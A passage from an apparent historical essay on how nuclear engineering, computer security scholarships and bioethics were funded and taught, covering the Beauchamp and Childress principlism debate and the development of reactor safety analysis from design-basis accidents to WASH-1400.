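Some universities gave up the separate degree. Kansas State University, which had one of the world's first nuclear curricula, dropped its major in 1996 and moved the courses into mechanical engineering. Corradini, Duderstadt and Martin wanted a national nuclear minor that mechanical or electrical engineers could add to their degrees. It would have taken 15 credit hours, compared with 30 for the traditional nuclear degree. An executive at one of the largest nuclear utilities told them that the industry mostly needed engineers from other branches who knew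 something about nuclear power. Christopher Hinton had told British universities much the same in the 1950s. Without enough students or federal money, American nuclear engineering began to look more like the British version.

### A recovery that followed the jobs

American universities awarded about 400 bachelor's degrees a year in nuclear engineering in the early to mid-1990s, according to *Graduation, Enrollment Rates Rise in Nuclear Engineering, Survey Says* (2007) from ORISE, the Oak Ridge institute that surveys the programmes. The number fell to about 120 in 2001, then rose to 655 by 2013, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2013 Data* (2014).

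New federal money arrived while nuclear engineering enrolment was recovering, but students seem to have responded first to the prospect of work. In Physics Today's *University Research Reactors Compete for DOE Handouts*, Alan Waltar, a department head, credited a surge in enrolment largely to a "hot job market" and very high starting salaries. Nuclear Engineering International reported that undergraduate numbers at Penn State had already doubled in three years when it began sharing a new grant with three other universities.

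The recovery did not last either. In 2022, the latest year with national figures, universities awarded 454 bachelor's degrees, a quarter fewer than in 2012, along with 267 master's degrees and 208 doctorates, the most doctorates since 1966 (ORISE, 2024). That autumn, the 25 programmes that gave ORISE enrolment figures had about 1,470 third- and fourth-year undergraduates and 1,590 graduate students. ORISE surveyed 35 programmes, so the true totals were higher. ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey* also reports that two programmes had closed or were closing, including the one at the University of Cincinnati, which had been short of nuclear staff in 1959.

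Enrolment has shown signs of rising again since then. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported record enrolment in autumn 2025, with 50 new students in nuclear engineering (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Undergraduate Student Enrollment* gives ten years of figures). Kansas State brought back its major the same autumn and quickly had more than 50 students, most of whom were already at the university and had switched majors or added a second. In KMUW's *A Kansas nuclear engineering program is back* (2026), the programme's director, Amir Bahadori, said the faculty were "not entirely sure" why interest had grown, but they guessed that one reason was AI and technology companies' interest in nuclear power.

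The major was fairly easy to restart because the university had kept its reactor and graduate courses throughout. Restarting would have been much harder at a university that had closed everything.

Federal support has grown too. ORAU's *The Role of Universities* puts the Energy Department's investment in nuclear education and research at over $1 billion. In July 2026, Penn State's *$2M DOE grant to fund development of nuclear industry readiness program* described a further $49 million for ten university-led projects in nuclear safety training and workforce development. Grants like these can keep teachers and reactors in place through a bad decade, but they have not kept student numbers steady.

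### Scholarships in return for government work

Computer security never had one patron as dominant as the Atomic Energy Commission. The Air Force paid for much of the early research. In the early 1990s Rebecca Bace, a government official, championed the first funding for the security research programmes at Purdue and the University of California at Davis, as she recalled in a comment on CERIAS's *Centers of Academic .... Adequacy* (2008). Those were two of the four major centres that Spafford counted in 1997, and in a subject that small, one person with a budget can influence where it grows.

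The best-known federal support for students is the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which began in 2000. The NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. According to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025), the government covers tuition and pays a stipend, and in return the student agrees to work in government cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Students must also do summer internships. If they don't find a qualifying job within 18 months of finishing their studies, the scholarship becomes a loan.

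The NSF recently renamed the scheme CyberAICorps and extended it to AI. Under the current rules, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, the agency expects to make up to 25 awards a year. A university can receive up to $2.5 million for scholarships, and teaching projects can receive up to $500,000. New awards could therefore total at most $62.5 million a year, and only if money is available and every award is a full scholarship grant.

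These rules also affect what students learn. Scholars who specialise in security or AI must now take at least four courses in their own subject and two in the other, so a university that wants the money has to offer both. It must also show that its programme is strong, and can cite accreditation or the National Security Agency's CAE designation as evidence.

The scholarship-for-service bargain depends on the government hiring the graduates, and since 2025 it has often failed to hire them. Budget cuts that year led agencies to withdraw job offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported that some students could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars.

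In spring 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cancelled its summer internships for scholars because its parent department had no regular funding and could not hire. The 18-month deadline still applied, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reported that a backlog of graduates without posts was already growing and that the scheme faced proposed budget cuts. The NSF was nevertheless inviting universities to apply for new scholarships that April and July.

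Nuclear students in the 1990s could see a poor job market coming and choose another subject, but students on the security scholarship had signed their agreements before the hiring stopped, so they carried the risk themselves. The scheme was also a poor remedy for the shortage of university teachers that Spafford had described, because it required graduates to work for the government first.

### Did the money buy silence?

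A patron can influence a subject without giving orders, by funding research on some questions and not others. This is most worrying when researchers are supposed to judge the patron that funds them. Later patrons of bioethics had more at stake than the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, which did not run hospitals or sell drugs. The bioethicists those foundations supported were, if anything, more cautious than doctors about new medical technology.

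One source of money for bioethics was the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, who had just taken charge of the part run by the US National Institutes of Health, promised to spend some of its budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The share began at 3 percent, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5 percent. The Department of Energy, which ran the rest of the American effort, set aside about 3 percent of its genome budget. This gave bioethicists far more research money than they were used to, and the amount rose with spending on the science.

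Critics objected that researchers paid from the genome project's budget would study how to manage its results, for example by protecting patients' privacy, and would seldom ask whether the project deserved that budget. Defenders replied that the money went out as peer-reviewed grants to academics, who could publish whatever they found. They added that without a reserved share there might have been very little research on these problems before the science was finished. These replies deal well with the fear that officials would dictate findings, but they are weaker against the complaint about which questions would be studied, because the programme's managers still decided which topics to invite proposals on.

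Donations from drug companies caused a sharper dispute. In 2000 the *Hastings Center Report* published articles on Prozac, some of them critical, and the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, stopped giving the Center its annual $25,000. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The journal had printed the criticism despite the donation, but every other centre with a corporate donor could now see that it might lose funding if it did the same.

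The bioethicist Carl Elliott argued in 2001 that companies that paid bioethicists for advice were buying the appearance of scrutiny, since they could choose agreeable advisers and ignore unwelcome advice. Others replied that companies make serious moral decisions and will make worse ones if people trained in ethics refuse to talk to them. Many of these critics accepted paid advice as long as the adviser disclosed the payment. Disclosure helps readers judge what an adviser writes, but it does little to stop companies from choosing advisers who already agree with them.

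The conservative legal movement in the United States dealt with a similar problem by changing its donors. Its first public-interest law firms relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when government intervention helped their companies. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz advised the movement to depend less on business and to compete in the universities. Muehlhauser found that by the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that followed this advice.

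## How one textbook came to define bioethics

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics* has probably had the longest influence of anything the Kennedy Foundation's money helped to produce. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher, and James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics, wrote it as early members of the Kennedy Institute. They published it in 1979 and revised it through eight editions. Their approach, now known as principlism, is to reason from four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. In *The "Four Principles" at 40* (2019), Shea wrote that this approach had become something of a standard in bioethics classrooms and journals and in medicine itself.

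### Two texts from one institute

Beauchamp arrived at the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, when the word "bioethics" had no settled meaning yet. The biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter wanted it to cover human health and survival in relation to the whole environment. The Kennedy Institute used it mainly for moral problems in medical settings, such as who should receive an organ transplant. Early bioethicists preferred the institute's meaning, according to Stevens, and this left a smaller subject for a textbook to cover.

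The book's history overlaps with that of the Belmont Report, the federal guidelines for experiments on people. In 1974 Congress created a commission and told it to identify the basic ethical principles that should underlie such research. *Forming Bioethics* (Piarulli, 2012), an undergraduate thesis on the field's early texts, gives Beauchamp's account. He and Childress began lecturing and writing on the material for their book late in 1975, and they sent Oxford University Press a prospectus before the commission held its first retreat. About a year later Beauchamp, who was six years out of graduate school, began working with the commission and got the job of writing the Belmont Report.

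The commissioners had already chosen three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) but had said little about what they meant. Beauchamp developed them, drawing on the material he and Childress had collected. The commissioners wanted a short statement without much academic philosophy, so he cut his longer defences of the principles and reused them in the book. Much of the book's discussion of research also came from his work for the commission.

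In the finished report, each principle supports a practice. Evans (2022), in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, matches respect for persons with informed consent, beneficence with weighing risks against benefits, and justice with the fair selection of research subjects. Beauchamp and Childress made two main changes to this scheme. They separated non-maleficence, the duty not to harm, from beneficence, the duty to help. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes their reason, which is that people ordinarily regard the duty not to injure others as the stricter of the two. They also replaced respect for persons with respect for autonomy. Beauchamp thought the commission had conflated two duties, respecting people's choices and protecting those who cannot choose for themselves.

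Albert Jonsen and several other historians of the field think the book took its framework from the Belmont Report. Beauchamp denies this. The date of the prospectus supports him, although he and Childress could still have changed the book after he saw the commission's draft. Which came first made little difference to how the principles spread. Beauchamp helped write both texts, so researchers who needed federal approval learned nearly the same vocabulary as students who read the textbook.

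### Courses in need of a book

Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks Beauchamp and Childress's book succeeded because medical schools suddenly needed a textbook. By Baker's figures, the share of schools requiring a course in medical ethics rose from zero in 1972 to 84 percent in 1984. Publishers had produced no textbooks because there had been no market for them, and teachers of the new courses found the book available "to fill the void". Baker also thinks bioethicists moved into areas doctors had abandoned, and his account of the book extends that view to teaching.

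Baker's second figure, 84 percent, is probably too high. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, traces it to a 1985 study of schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years, and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* describes it similarly. Some of those schools may have offered only a few lectures within another course. The other surveys show a slower change.

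| Year | What the survey found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None of 94 schools required a course | Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser |
| 1974 | 97 of 107 schools taught medical ethics, but only 6 required any exposure to it | *Bioethics Education* |
| 1985 | 84 percent taught "human values" in the first two years | *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* |
| 1989 | 43 of 127 schools had a separate required course | *Bioethics Education* |
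| 2000 | 46 of 125 schools had a separate required course, and 104 taught ethics within another required course | *Bioethics Education* |
| 2008 | All 59 schools in the survey required coursework in bioethics | Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser |

Even so, many teachers in the 1980s were looking for something to assign. When Arthur Caplan taught a first bioethics course to medical students at Columbia University in spring 1981, there were few textbooks and even fewer anthologies. Caplan recalled in *Bioethics Grows Up* (2008) that teachers had to hunt for good articles and pay a large photocopying bill. This supports Baker's account of the shortage. But Beauchamp and Childress's textbook had been in print for two years by then, so teachers evidently still needed much more than that one book.

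Rival books soon followed, including Robert Veatch's *A Theory of Medical Ethics* in 1981 and Tristram Engelhardt's *Foundations of Bioethics* in 1986. Edmund Pellegrino, a physician, and David Thomasma, a theologian, built a theory on the doctor's duty to do good. All of them wanted to give bioethics a single foundation, and none won general support. Critics found Veatch's theory too hypothetical and Engelhardt's too morally thin, while Pellegrino and Thomasma's relied too heavily on philosophical claims about the nature of medicine. Piarulli adds a more general reason, which is that early bioethicists had applied the grand theories of their old disciplines to hospital cases and found them little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* likewise reports that most philosophers who write on bioethics have avoided high moral theory.

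Being early helped Beauchamp and Childress, but teachers also chose their book over competing ones. In 1989 two thirds of medical schools still had no separate required ethics course. Many teachers therefore first chose a text when they could have picked Veatch or Engelhardt instead.

### A patient who refuses blood

The four principles bind "prima facie", meaning each one holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it in the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* adds that they have no fixed ranking, so nobody can settle a conflict between them by looking up which comes first.

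Suppose a 35-year-old woman is bleeding heavily after an operation. Her doctors expect her to recover if they give her a blood transfusion and to die if they don't. She is a Jehovah's Witness and believes that God forbids her to accept blood. She understands what the doctors have told her and refuses the transfusion.

Respect for autonomy forbids the doctors to override her. It also requires them to act, as *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* explains in its summary of the principles. They must give her the relevant information, check that she has understood it, and make sure that the choice is her own, which might mean talking to her without her family in the room. Beneficence, the duty to prevent harm and do good, favours the transfusion. Non-maleficence counts against holding her down to give it. Justice, the fair distribution of benefits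 and burdens, has little bearing on her case unless the alternatives to blood are so scarce that another patient would go without.

The doctors can now see that the conflict is mainly between autonomy and beneficence, but they cannot tell from the principles alone what to do. Beauchamp and Childress offer two further steps. *Specification*, which they took from the philosopher Henry Richardson, turns a broad principle into a narrower rule by stating when and to whom it applies. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not give a competent, informed adult a treatment that she has freely refused for herself, even if she will die without it". "Do good" might become "offer every effective treatment that the patient will accept", which no longer conflicts with the first rule.

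David DeGrazia, who proposed applying Richardson's method to the four principles, added the condition that a new rule must fit the other norms one accepts. The rule about refusal fits them fairly well. It is consistent with the common view that an adult may refuse an amputation, and because it covers only what she refuses "for herself", it does not allow parents to refuse blood for a child.

*Balancing* means judging how much weight each principle has in a particular case, and doctors need it when the facts are less clear. For example, the woman might be unconscious and carrying a card refusing blood, which she signed six years ago, while her brother says she has since left the faith. If he is right and the doctors withhold blood, she dies for a belief she no longer holds, but if he is wrong and they give it, they do something she considers gravely sinful. They have to decide how strong the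 evidence of her present wishes is, and how strong it needs to be when one of the mistakes is fatal.

*Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that specification and balancing both require a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks. In the transfusion case, for example, doctors cannot say how much good the blood would do without deciding whether a longer life benefits someone who believes she has betrayed God to get it.

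### "Chapter headings"

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in a 1990 article to name what they considered a mistake. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) traces their dispute with Beauchamp and Childress from that article to the final edition of Beauchamp and Childress's textbook.

Clouser and Gert argued that in a theory such as utilitarianism, a principle is shorthand for the whole theory. People unsure what the principle of utility requires can go back to the theory and work it out. They said the four principles have no such theory behind them. Beauchamp and Childress had taken an emphasis on autonomy from Kant, on good consequences from Mill and on justice from Rawls, but left out the reasoning that connected each idea to the rest of its author's thought. Clouser and Gert concluded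 that the principles were only chapter headings, reminders of topics to consider, which guide people only when they already know what to do. They also thought that mixing theories this way taught students to choose whichever one suited the case.

They also thought specification did not help. A second doctor might specify autonomy as "respect a patient's choice unless it will end her ability to make any more choices", and give the woman blood. The four principles do not rule this out. Each hospital could therefore specify the principles in its own way, and patients could not know in advance what "respect for autonomy" meant there.

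Clouser and Gert later joined with Charles Culver to develop a third complaint, that the principles blur the line between moral rules and moral ideals. People can obey a rule such as "do not deceive" all the time, and they deserve punishment if they break it without a good reason. Helping everyone in need is impossible, so helping is an ideal that people are encouraged to follow but not required to, unless they have a special duty. Gert's theory gives a procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule. The person deciding describes the case in terms that anyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everyone knew that people were allowed to break the rule in similar cases. Forcing blood on the woman breaks the rule against taking away people's freedom. It probably also fails Gert's test, because people might avoid hospitals if they knew that doctors could overrule competent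 adults.

In their final edition, Beauchamp and Childress concede that they have no general ethical theory, and that it is unreasonable to expect much more from the principles than a classification scheme until someone specifies them. But they deny that anyone starts from bare principles. Doctors also bring moral intuitions, the law, professional standards and norms that people everywhere share, and over time they adjust these until they fit together. On rules and ideals, Beauchamp and Childress quote Gert's own admission that people must help a child who collapses in their arms, which supports their earlier claim that morality sometimes requires people to help others.

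Annoni thinks the reply only half succeeds, because it explains where the principles get their content but not why that content has any authority, especially when doctors specify rules for their own conduct. Annoni also thinks Gert's side was wrong to try to derive medical ethics from general morality alone, because doctors have duties that other people do not. The argument over specification continues in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), which examines it in light of the thesis that no set of rules can fully capture moral judgement.

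The objection weakens the book more as philosophy than as a textbook. Students who are new to hospital work need a list of things to check before they act, and good chapter headings provide one. Even *A Matter of Principles?*, a First Things review of a collection of essays critical of principlism, acknowledged that the approach had considerable benefits for teaching.

### Cases, care and solidarity

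Other critics, casuists such as Jonsen, begin with cases. They would compare the woman with patients whose cases people already agree on, such as the adult who refuses an amputation and the child whose parents refuse blood, and ask which she resembles more. *Bioethics Education* explains that casuists regard cases as the main source of moral knowledge, while principlists tend to use them as illustrations. Casuists also prefer real cases, with all their complications, to short invented ones like the transfusion example.

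The two sides have since moved closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonsen came to accept that principles help to justify a decision, and Beauchamp and Childress accepted that cases help to shape the principles. The influential handbook that Jonsen wrote with two colleagues for hospital ethics consultants even includes a pocket card with a table of the four principles.

Care ethics developed from the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan, partly in response to theories based on principles. Care ethicists ask what people need from one another and how they can keep their relationships intact. They would want to know whether the transfusion patient was frightened, who would look after her children, and whether she expected her congregation to abandon her if she accepted blood. Principlists can ask these questions too, but they are likely to treat the answers as evidence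 about her autonomy. *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* discusses care ethics alongside principlism and advises medical schools not to teach the four principles as their only theory.

*Bioethics Education* adds the practical criticism that the usual teaching cases overlook the many hospital conflicts that come from poor communication or from the way the institution works. A class that debates whether doctors may overrule a family can easily miss what made the family angry.

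Some critics in Europe object to the choice of principles. Rendtorff and Kemp proposed a different four: autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. Druedahl, Lebret and Minssen argue that the American list overlooks solidarity, which is important in Denmark, where taxpayers fund the health service together. *Principles for Just Prioritization of Expensive Biological Therapies*, a study of how Danish hospitals should ration costly drugs, discusses both criticisms. It still uses Beauchamp and Childress's theory, on the grounds that it is among the most influential in the field and is used worldwide.

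### Principles that suited officials

The sociologist John Evans argues in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (2000) and later work that the principles spread because government officials needed something they could apply. In the 1960s, he writes, scientists and theologians debated medicine's ends, asking whether it should try to perfect humanity, obey God or remove inequality. When Congress became interested, the government became the main audience for ethical argument.

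Evans argues that Americans do not trust officials to use their own moral judgement, so officials had to appear to be following rules. The Belmont Report described its principles as "generally accepted in our cultural tradition", so an official who applied them could claim to be carrying out the public's values. Because there were only a few principles, a decision looked like a simple weighing that outsiders could check, much like a cost-benefit analysis. The principles also suited American law, which mostly lets people pursue their own idea of a good life as long as they don't harm anyone else. Doctors had little reason to object, since doing good and avoiding harm were already the basis of medical morality.

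Evans thinks this success narrowed the debate. Once the government had adopted a fixed list of ends, committees could discuss only whether a particular experiment or technology served them. Theologians, who wanted to argue about the ends themselves, lost interest in research ethics and left. Evans's best example is germline editing, which changes genes that a person's descendants will inherit. Someone who believes humans should not have this power must restate the belief as a claim about harm to some individual. Apart from safety, the best argument bioethicists could find within the principles was that people who do not exist yet have not consented.

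Research committees have the same difficulty with disability. A critic might worry that a trial of cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing, will encourage society to see deafness as a defect. The committee reviewing the trial can consider whether it will harm participants, but has no way to weigh a change in social attitudes.

There is good evidence that officials wanted ethics in this form. Congress asked the commission for "basic ethical principles" two years before Beauchamp became involved. Stevens describes similar pressure on the Hastings Center. In 1971 a contact at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned that administrators would not be very interested in the Center unless it tried to resolve problems as well as analyse them.

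Evans's argument explains the success of the Belmont Report better than that of the textbook. The federal government made the report's principles the standard for reviewing research on people, but it did not tell medical schools to teach from Beauchamp and Childress. The principles may also be less restrictive than Evans suggests. He considers them dominant in Britain too, yet British medical educators agreed on a core curriculum that includes the distribution of resources and the doctor's role in society.

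An American group that included Culver, one of principlism's critics, proposed a narrower curriculum in *Basic Curricular Goals in Medical Ethics* (1985). According to *Bioethics Education*, the curriculum's seven items included obtaining valid consent and knowing what to do when a patient refuses treatment. The group left out abortion and the just distribution of health care because its members could not agree on them. American teachers therefore had a reason unrelated to the four principles to avoid arguments about ends.

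Philosophers and other writers who address the general public still have such arguments, and Evans does not claim otherwise. His remedy for policy, according to a review in Commonweal, is for social scientists to find out which values citizens apply to new technologies. Bioethicists would then weigh those values as they now weigh the four principles.

### Was it lock-in?

The book may dominate because it has kept winning comparisons with its rivals on merit, or because switching to a rival is difficult (lock-in). Its revisions are consistent with both explanations.

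In the first edition, Beauchamp and Childress justified the principles by appealing to moral theory. Beauchamp preferred a form of utilitarianism and Childress a form of duty-based ethics, but they found that both theories supported much the same principles. Critics complained that the connection between the theories and the principles was unclear. In the fourth edition (1994), Beauchamp and Childress kept all four principles but based them on "common morality", the norms that all morally serious people share. Annoni notes that this idea did not appear in the first three editions, and sees the change as an attempt to take over part of Gert's theory.

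The four principles probably survived both because too many people used them by 1994 for anyone to reconsider them and because they are ordinary moral ideas that almost any ethical foundation will support, as Beauchamp and Childress had said from the beginning. Beauchamp and Childress also adopted their critics' best ideas, which gave teachers less reason to change books.

Bioethics syllabuses suggest that teachers were not locked in to any one book. DuBois and Burkemper (2002), in *Ethics education in U.S. medical schools*, asked all 121 four-year medical schools for the syllabuses of their required ethics teaching. Of the 87 that replied, 69 required a formal ethics course, and 58 of those sent a syllabus. These syllabuses listed 1,191 different readings, of which only eight appeared at more than six schools. Some of those eight may have been very widely used, but most readings varied from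 school to school.

Recent courses vary too. In autumn 2024 the University of Iowa was still teaching *Foundations in Healthcare Ethics*, an elective for medical and graduate students that covers principles as one of four frameworks, along with virtue, circumstances and consequences. In spring 2026 a course at City Tech, a college in New York, assigned articles on patients' capacity to make decisions and on refusals of care based on misinformation. By contrast, the University of Sharjah's medical school in the United Arab Emirates expects students to apply the "four principles of Beauchamp and Childress", according to *Health professions students' approaches towards practice-driven ethical dilemmas*. These three courses may not be typical, but they show that a teacher can still choose how much space to give the principles.

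Most people in the field share the book's vocabulary. A doctor who explains a decision to an ethics committee in terms of autonomy and beneficence can expect the committee to understand. Every newcomer who learns these terms makes them more useful to the next, an effect that economists call increasing returns. The Danish study of drug rationing is close to a direct example of lock-in, because it used the four principles for their popularity when a European alternative was available.

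This may do little harm in ordinary cases. Principlists, casuists and Gert would probably all let the woman refuse the transfusion. The harm is likely to be greater for questions where the four principles work badly, such as what people owe one another as members of a shared health service, or whether anyone should change the genes of future generations.

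## How nuclear engineering changed what it taught about accidents

Beauchamp and Childress kept their four principles for forty years but changed the arguments for them. Nuclear engineers made a more central change to their subject when they changed how they judged whether a reactor was safe. At first they showed that a plant could survive a short list of bad accidents. From the 1970s they also learned to estimate the likelihood of accidents on a very long list, although many of them doubted that it was possible.

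### Books about neutrons

*Pile Theory* (1950), the first American reactor textbook, explained how neutrons move, slow down and leak out of a reactor. Its last ten pages covered control and changes in power. Its successor, Glasstone and Edlund's *The Elements of Nuclear Reactor Theory* (1952), came out of lectures at Oak Ridge and was nearly six times as long. It had 31 pages on reactor control, but none of its 14 chapter titles referred to accidents or safety.

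Controlling the chain reaction is part of safety, since one that grows too fast can wreck a reactor. Even after the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fragments in the fuel go on producing heat, at first a few percent of full power, and this can melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. Cooling the fuel depends on pumps, valves, pipes and operators, and students could not learn much about those from neutron theory.

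The poor exercises and inconsistent data that the Wayne State professor complained about in 1959 mattered for safety. Students learn to calculate a safety margin by practising, but Glasstone and Edlund set no problems for their first four chapters. Inconsistent data mattered because an engineer who knows a material's strength only to within 20 percent cannot show that a 10 percent margin is enough.

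The official definition of the subject did not list accidents as a separate topic either. According to Johnston, the American Nuclear Society and the engineering educators expected expertise in 1960 in reactor analysis and design, radiation effects, shielding, uses of radiation, the handling of radioactive materials, and the design of nuclear energy systems. A teacher could cover accidents under design, but the list did not require it. By then, reactors had already suffered serious damage at Chalk River in Canada in 1952, at Windscale in Britain in 1957 and near Los Angeles in 1959.

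### Surviving the worst credible accident

Regulators had to think about accidents sooner than textbook writers did. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee on reactor safety, led by the physicist Edward Teller, whose first answer was distance. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the committee's formula for how far away the public should live:

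distance in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

One of the Hanford reactors produced 250,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and a hundredth of that is five, so the reactor needed an empty zone five miles in every direction. The zones around some Hanford reactors extended beyond even that huge site. A large modern power station, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would have needed more than 17 miles, and few electricity companies could have built one near their customers.

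The committee then asked General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford, for "foolproof" safety devices, but GE never found any. Designers and regulators came to rely instead on the *design-basis accident*, an accident chosen in advance that a reactor's safety systems must be able to withstand. They originally called it the maximum credible accident.

Designers start by listing the events that could credibly begin an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, an ejected control rod or the loss of outside electricity. They leave out events that are possible but that they do not consider credible, such as a meteor strike. Suppose the worst event on the list is a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. The water inside is under such pressure that much of it flashes to steam and blows out through the hole. The chain reaction stops, but the hot fuel keeps heating up.

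The designer now makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that the reactor was at full power and that one emergency pump fails to start, and provides more emergency cooling than the calculation requires. The plant also has several barriers between the fuel and the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a nearly leaktight containment building encloses everything. If one barrier breaks, as the pipe has here, the others should still hold. The designer then calculates the highest fuel temperature and containment pressure, and the plant passes if both stay below their limits.

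This method is easy to teach and check, and it does not require knowing how often large pipes break, which nobody knew in the 1950s. But calling an event "credible" is a judgement about probability, and designers could make it without giving a number or a reason. The method also draws attention to the biggest single failure, while a plant that can survive its largest pipe breaking may still be vulnerable to a small leak that its operators misunderstand.

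### Failed attempts to calculate the odds

In 1953 the head of statistics at GE's Hanford works proposed calculating the probability of a disaster directly. The idea was that disasters come at the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so engineers could study each link and combine the results. GE concluded within eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff could not think of every path to failure, and their failure records were in the wrong form. Education was also a problem, because the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. GE kept trying, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no successful model.

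The Commission did no better. Its first large study of accident consequences, in 1957, described an alarming worst case but offered only expert guesses about its likelihood, and some experts refused to guess. In 1965 its staff updated the study and found worse consequences, because reactors had become larger. They hoped that a low probability would put these consequences in context, but the contractor they hired estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶ a year. At the smaller figure, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The staff did not believe the estimate, partly because it is hard to calculate the probability of accidents in which one cause disables several parts at once, and they did not publish the update.

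In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see that update. The Commission refused but promised a new study. In 1972 its adviser Stephen Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to lead the study. Rasmussen warned that the results might be quite inaccurate, and Hanauer replied that they might have to learn by trying.

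In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock (2021) warns against treating what followed as inevitable. He describes decades of frustration and a difficult debate inside the Commission about whether to go ahead. GE and other companies had been pressing for probabilistic methods since the late 1960s, so the method had supporters before Gravel. But the Commission paid for a study on this scale because of a political problem.

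### Two pumps with the same fault

Rasmussen's team used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method of estimating the frequency and consequences of accidents by combining the failure probabilities of a plant's parts. It relies on two kinds of diagram that engineers had developed for missiles and spacecraft.

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling. The tree branches according to whether the reactor shuts down, then whether the backup pumps work, then whether the containment building holds. Each path is a possible accident. To estimate how often it would happen, an analyst multiplies the frequency of the first event by the probability of each branch along the path.

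A *fault tree* starts with a failure, such as "no water from the backup pumps", and works back to its causes. An "or" gate joins two causes if either would be enough, and an "and" gate joins them if both must happen together. The analyst fills in the probabilities of the basic causes, such as a stuck valve or a mechanic's mistake, and calculates the probability of the failure at the top. Analysts can therefore estimate how likely a complete system is to fail even if it never has.

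Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause that always disables both, such as a mechanic putting the wrong oil in each. The chance of a shared failure is a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. Each pump then has a 0.009 chance of failing for its own reasons, and the chance that both do so at once is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Adding the two gives a 0.001081 chance of losing both pumps, or about 1 in 925. Each pump is as reliable as before when tested alone, but the plant is more than ten times as likely to lose both.

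| Chance that every pump fails | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third pump adds almost no safety if the shared cause disables it too, though an engineer who knew only the first calculation might expect it to make the plant a hundred times safer. A pump of a different design, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, would probably help far more.

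Students therefore need to learn to look for things that supposedly separate systems share, such as a cable, a room that can flood or an error in a manual. To find these links and estimate their effects, engineers need some probability theory, good maintenance records and an understanding of how people make mistakes, as well as reactor physics.

Real plants have had failures of this kind. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to the systems they needed to shut it down. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the emergency power supply survived an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it and three reactor cores melted.

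### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in January 1975 and published Rasmussen's results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study had taken 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They analysed two plants in detail and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980.

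The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across 100 American reactors. It found that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody. It put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, about the same as for a meteor hitting an American town. Its probabilities, it said, might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

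The study found that core melts were more likely than experts had expected, but usually much less harmful than many people feared. It also found that the large pipe break, the classic design-basis accident, contributed less to the total risk than engineers had thought, while small leaks, human errors and interruptions that required a reactor to shut down contributed more. Engineers who had studied mainly the largest break had therefore prepared for only one of several important kinds of accident.

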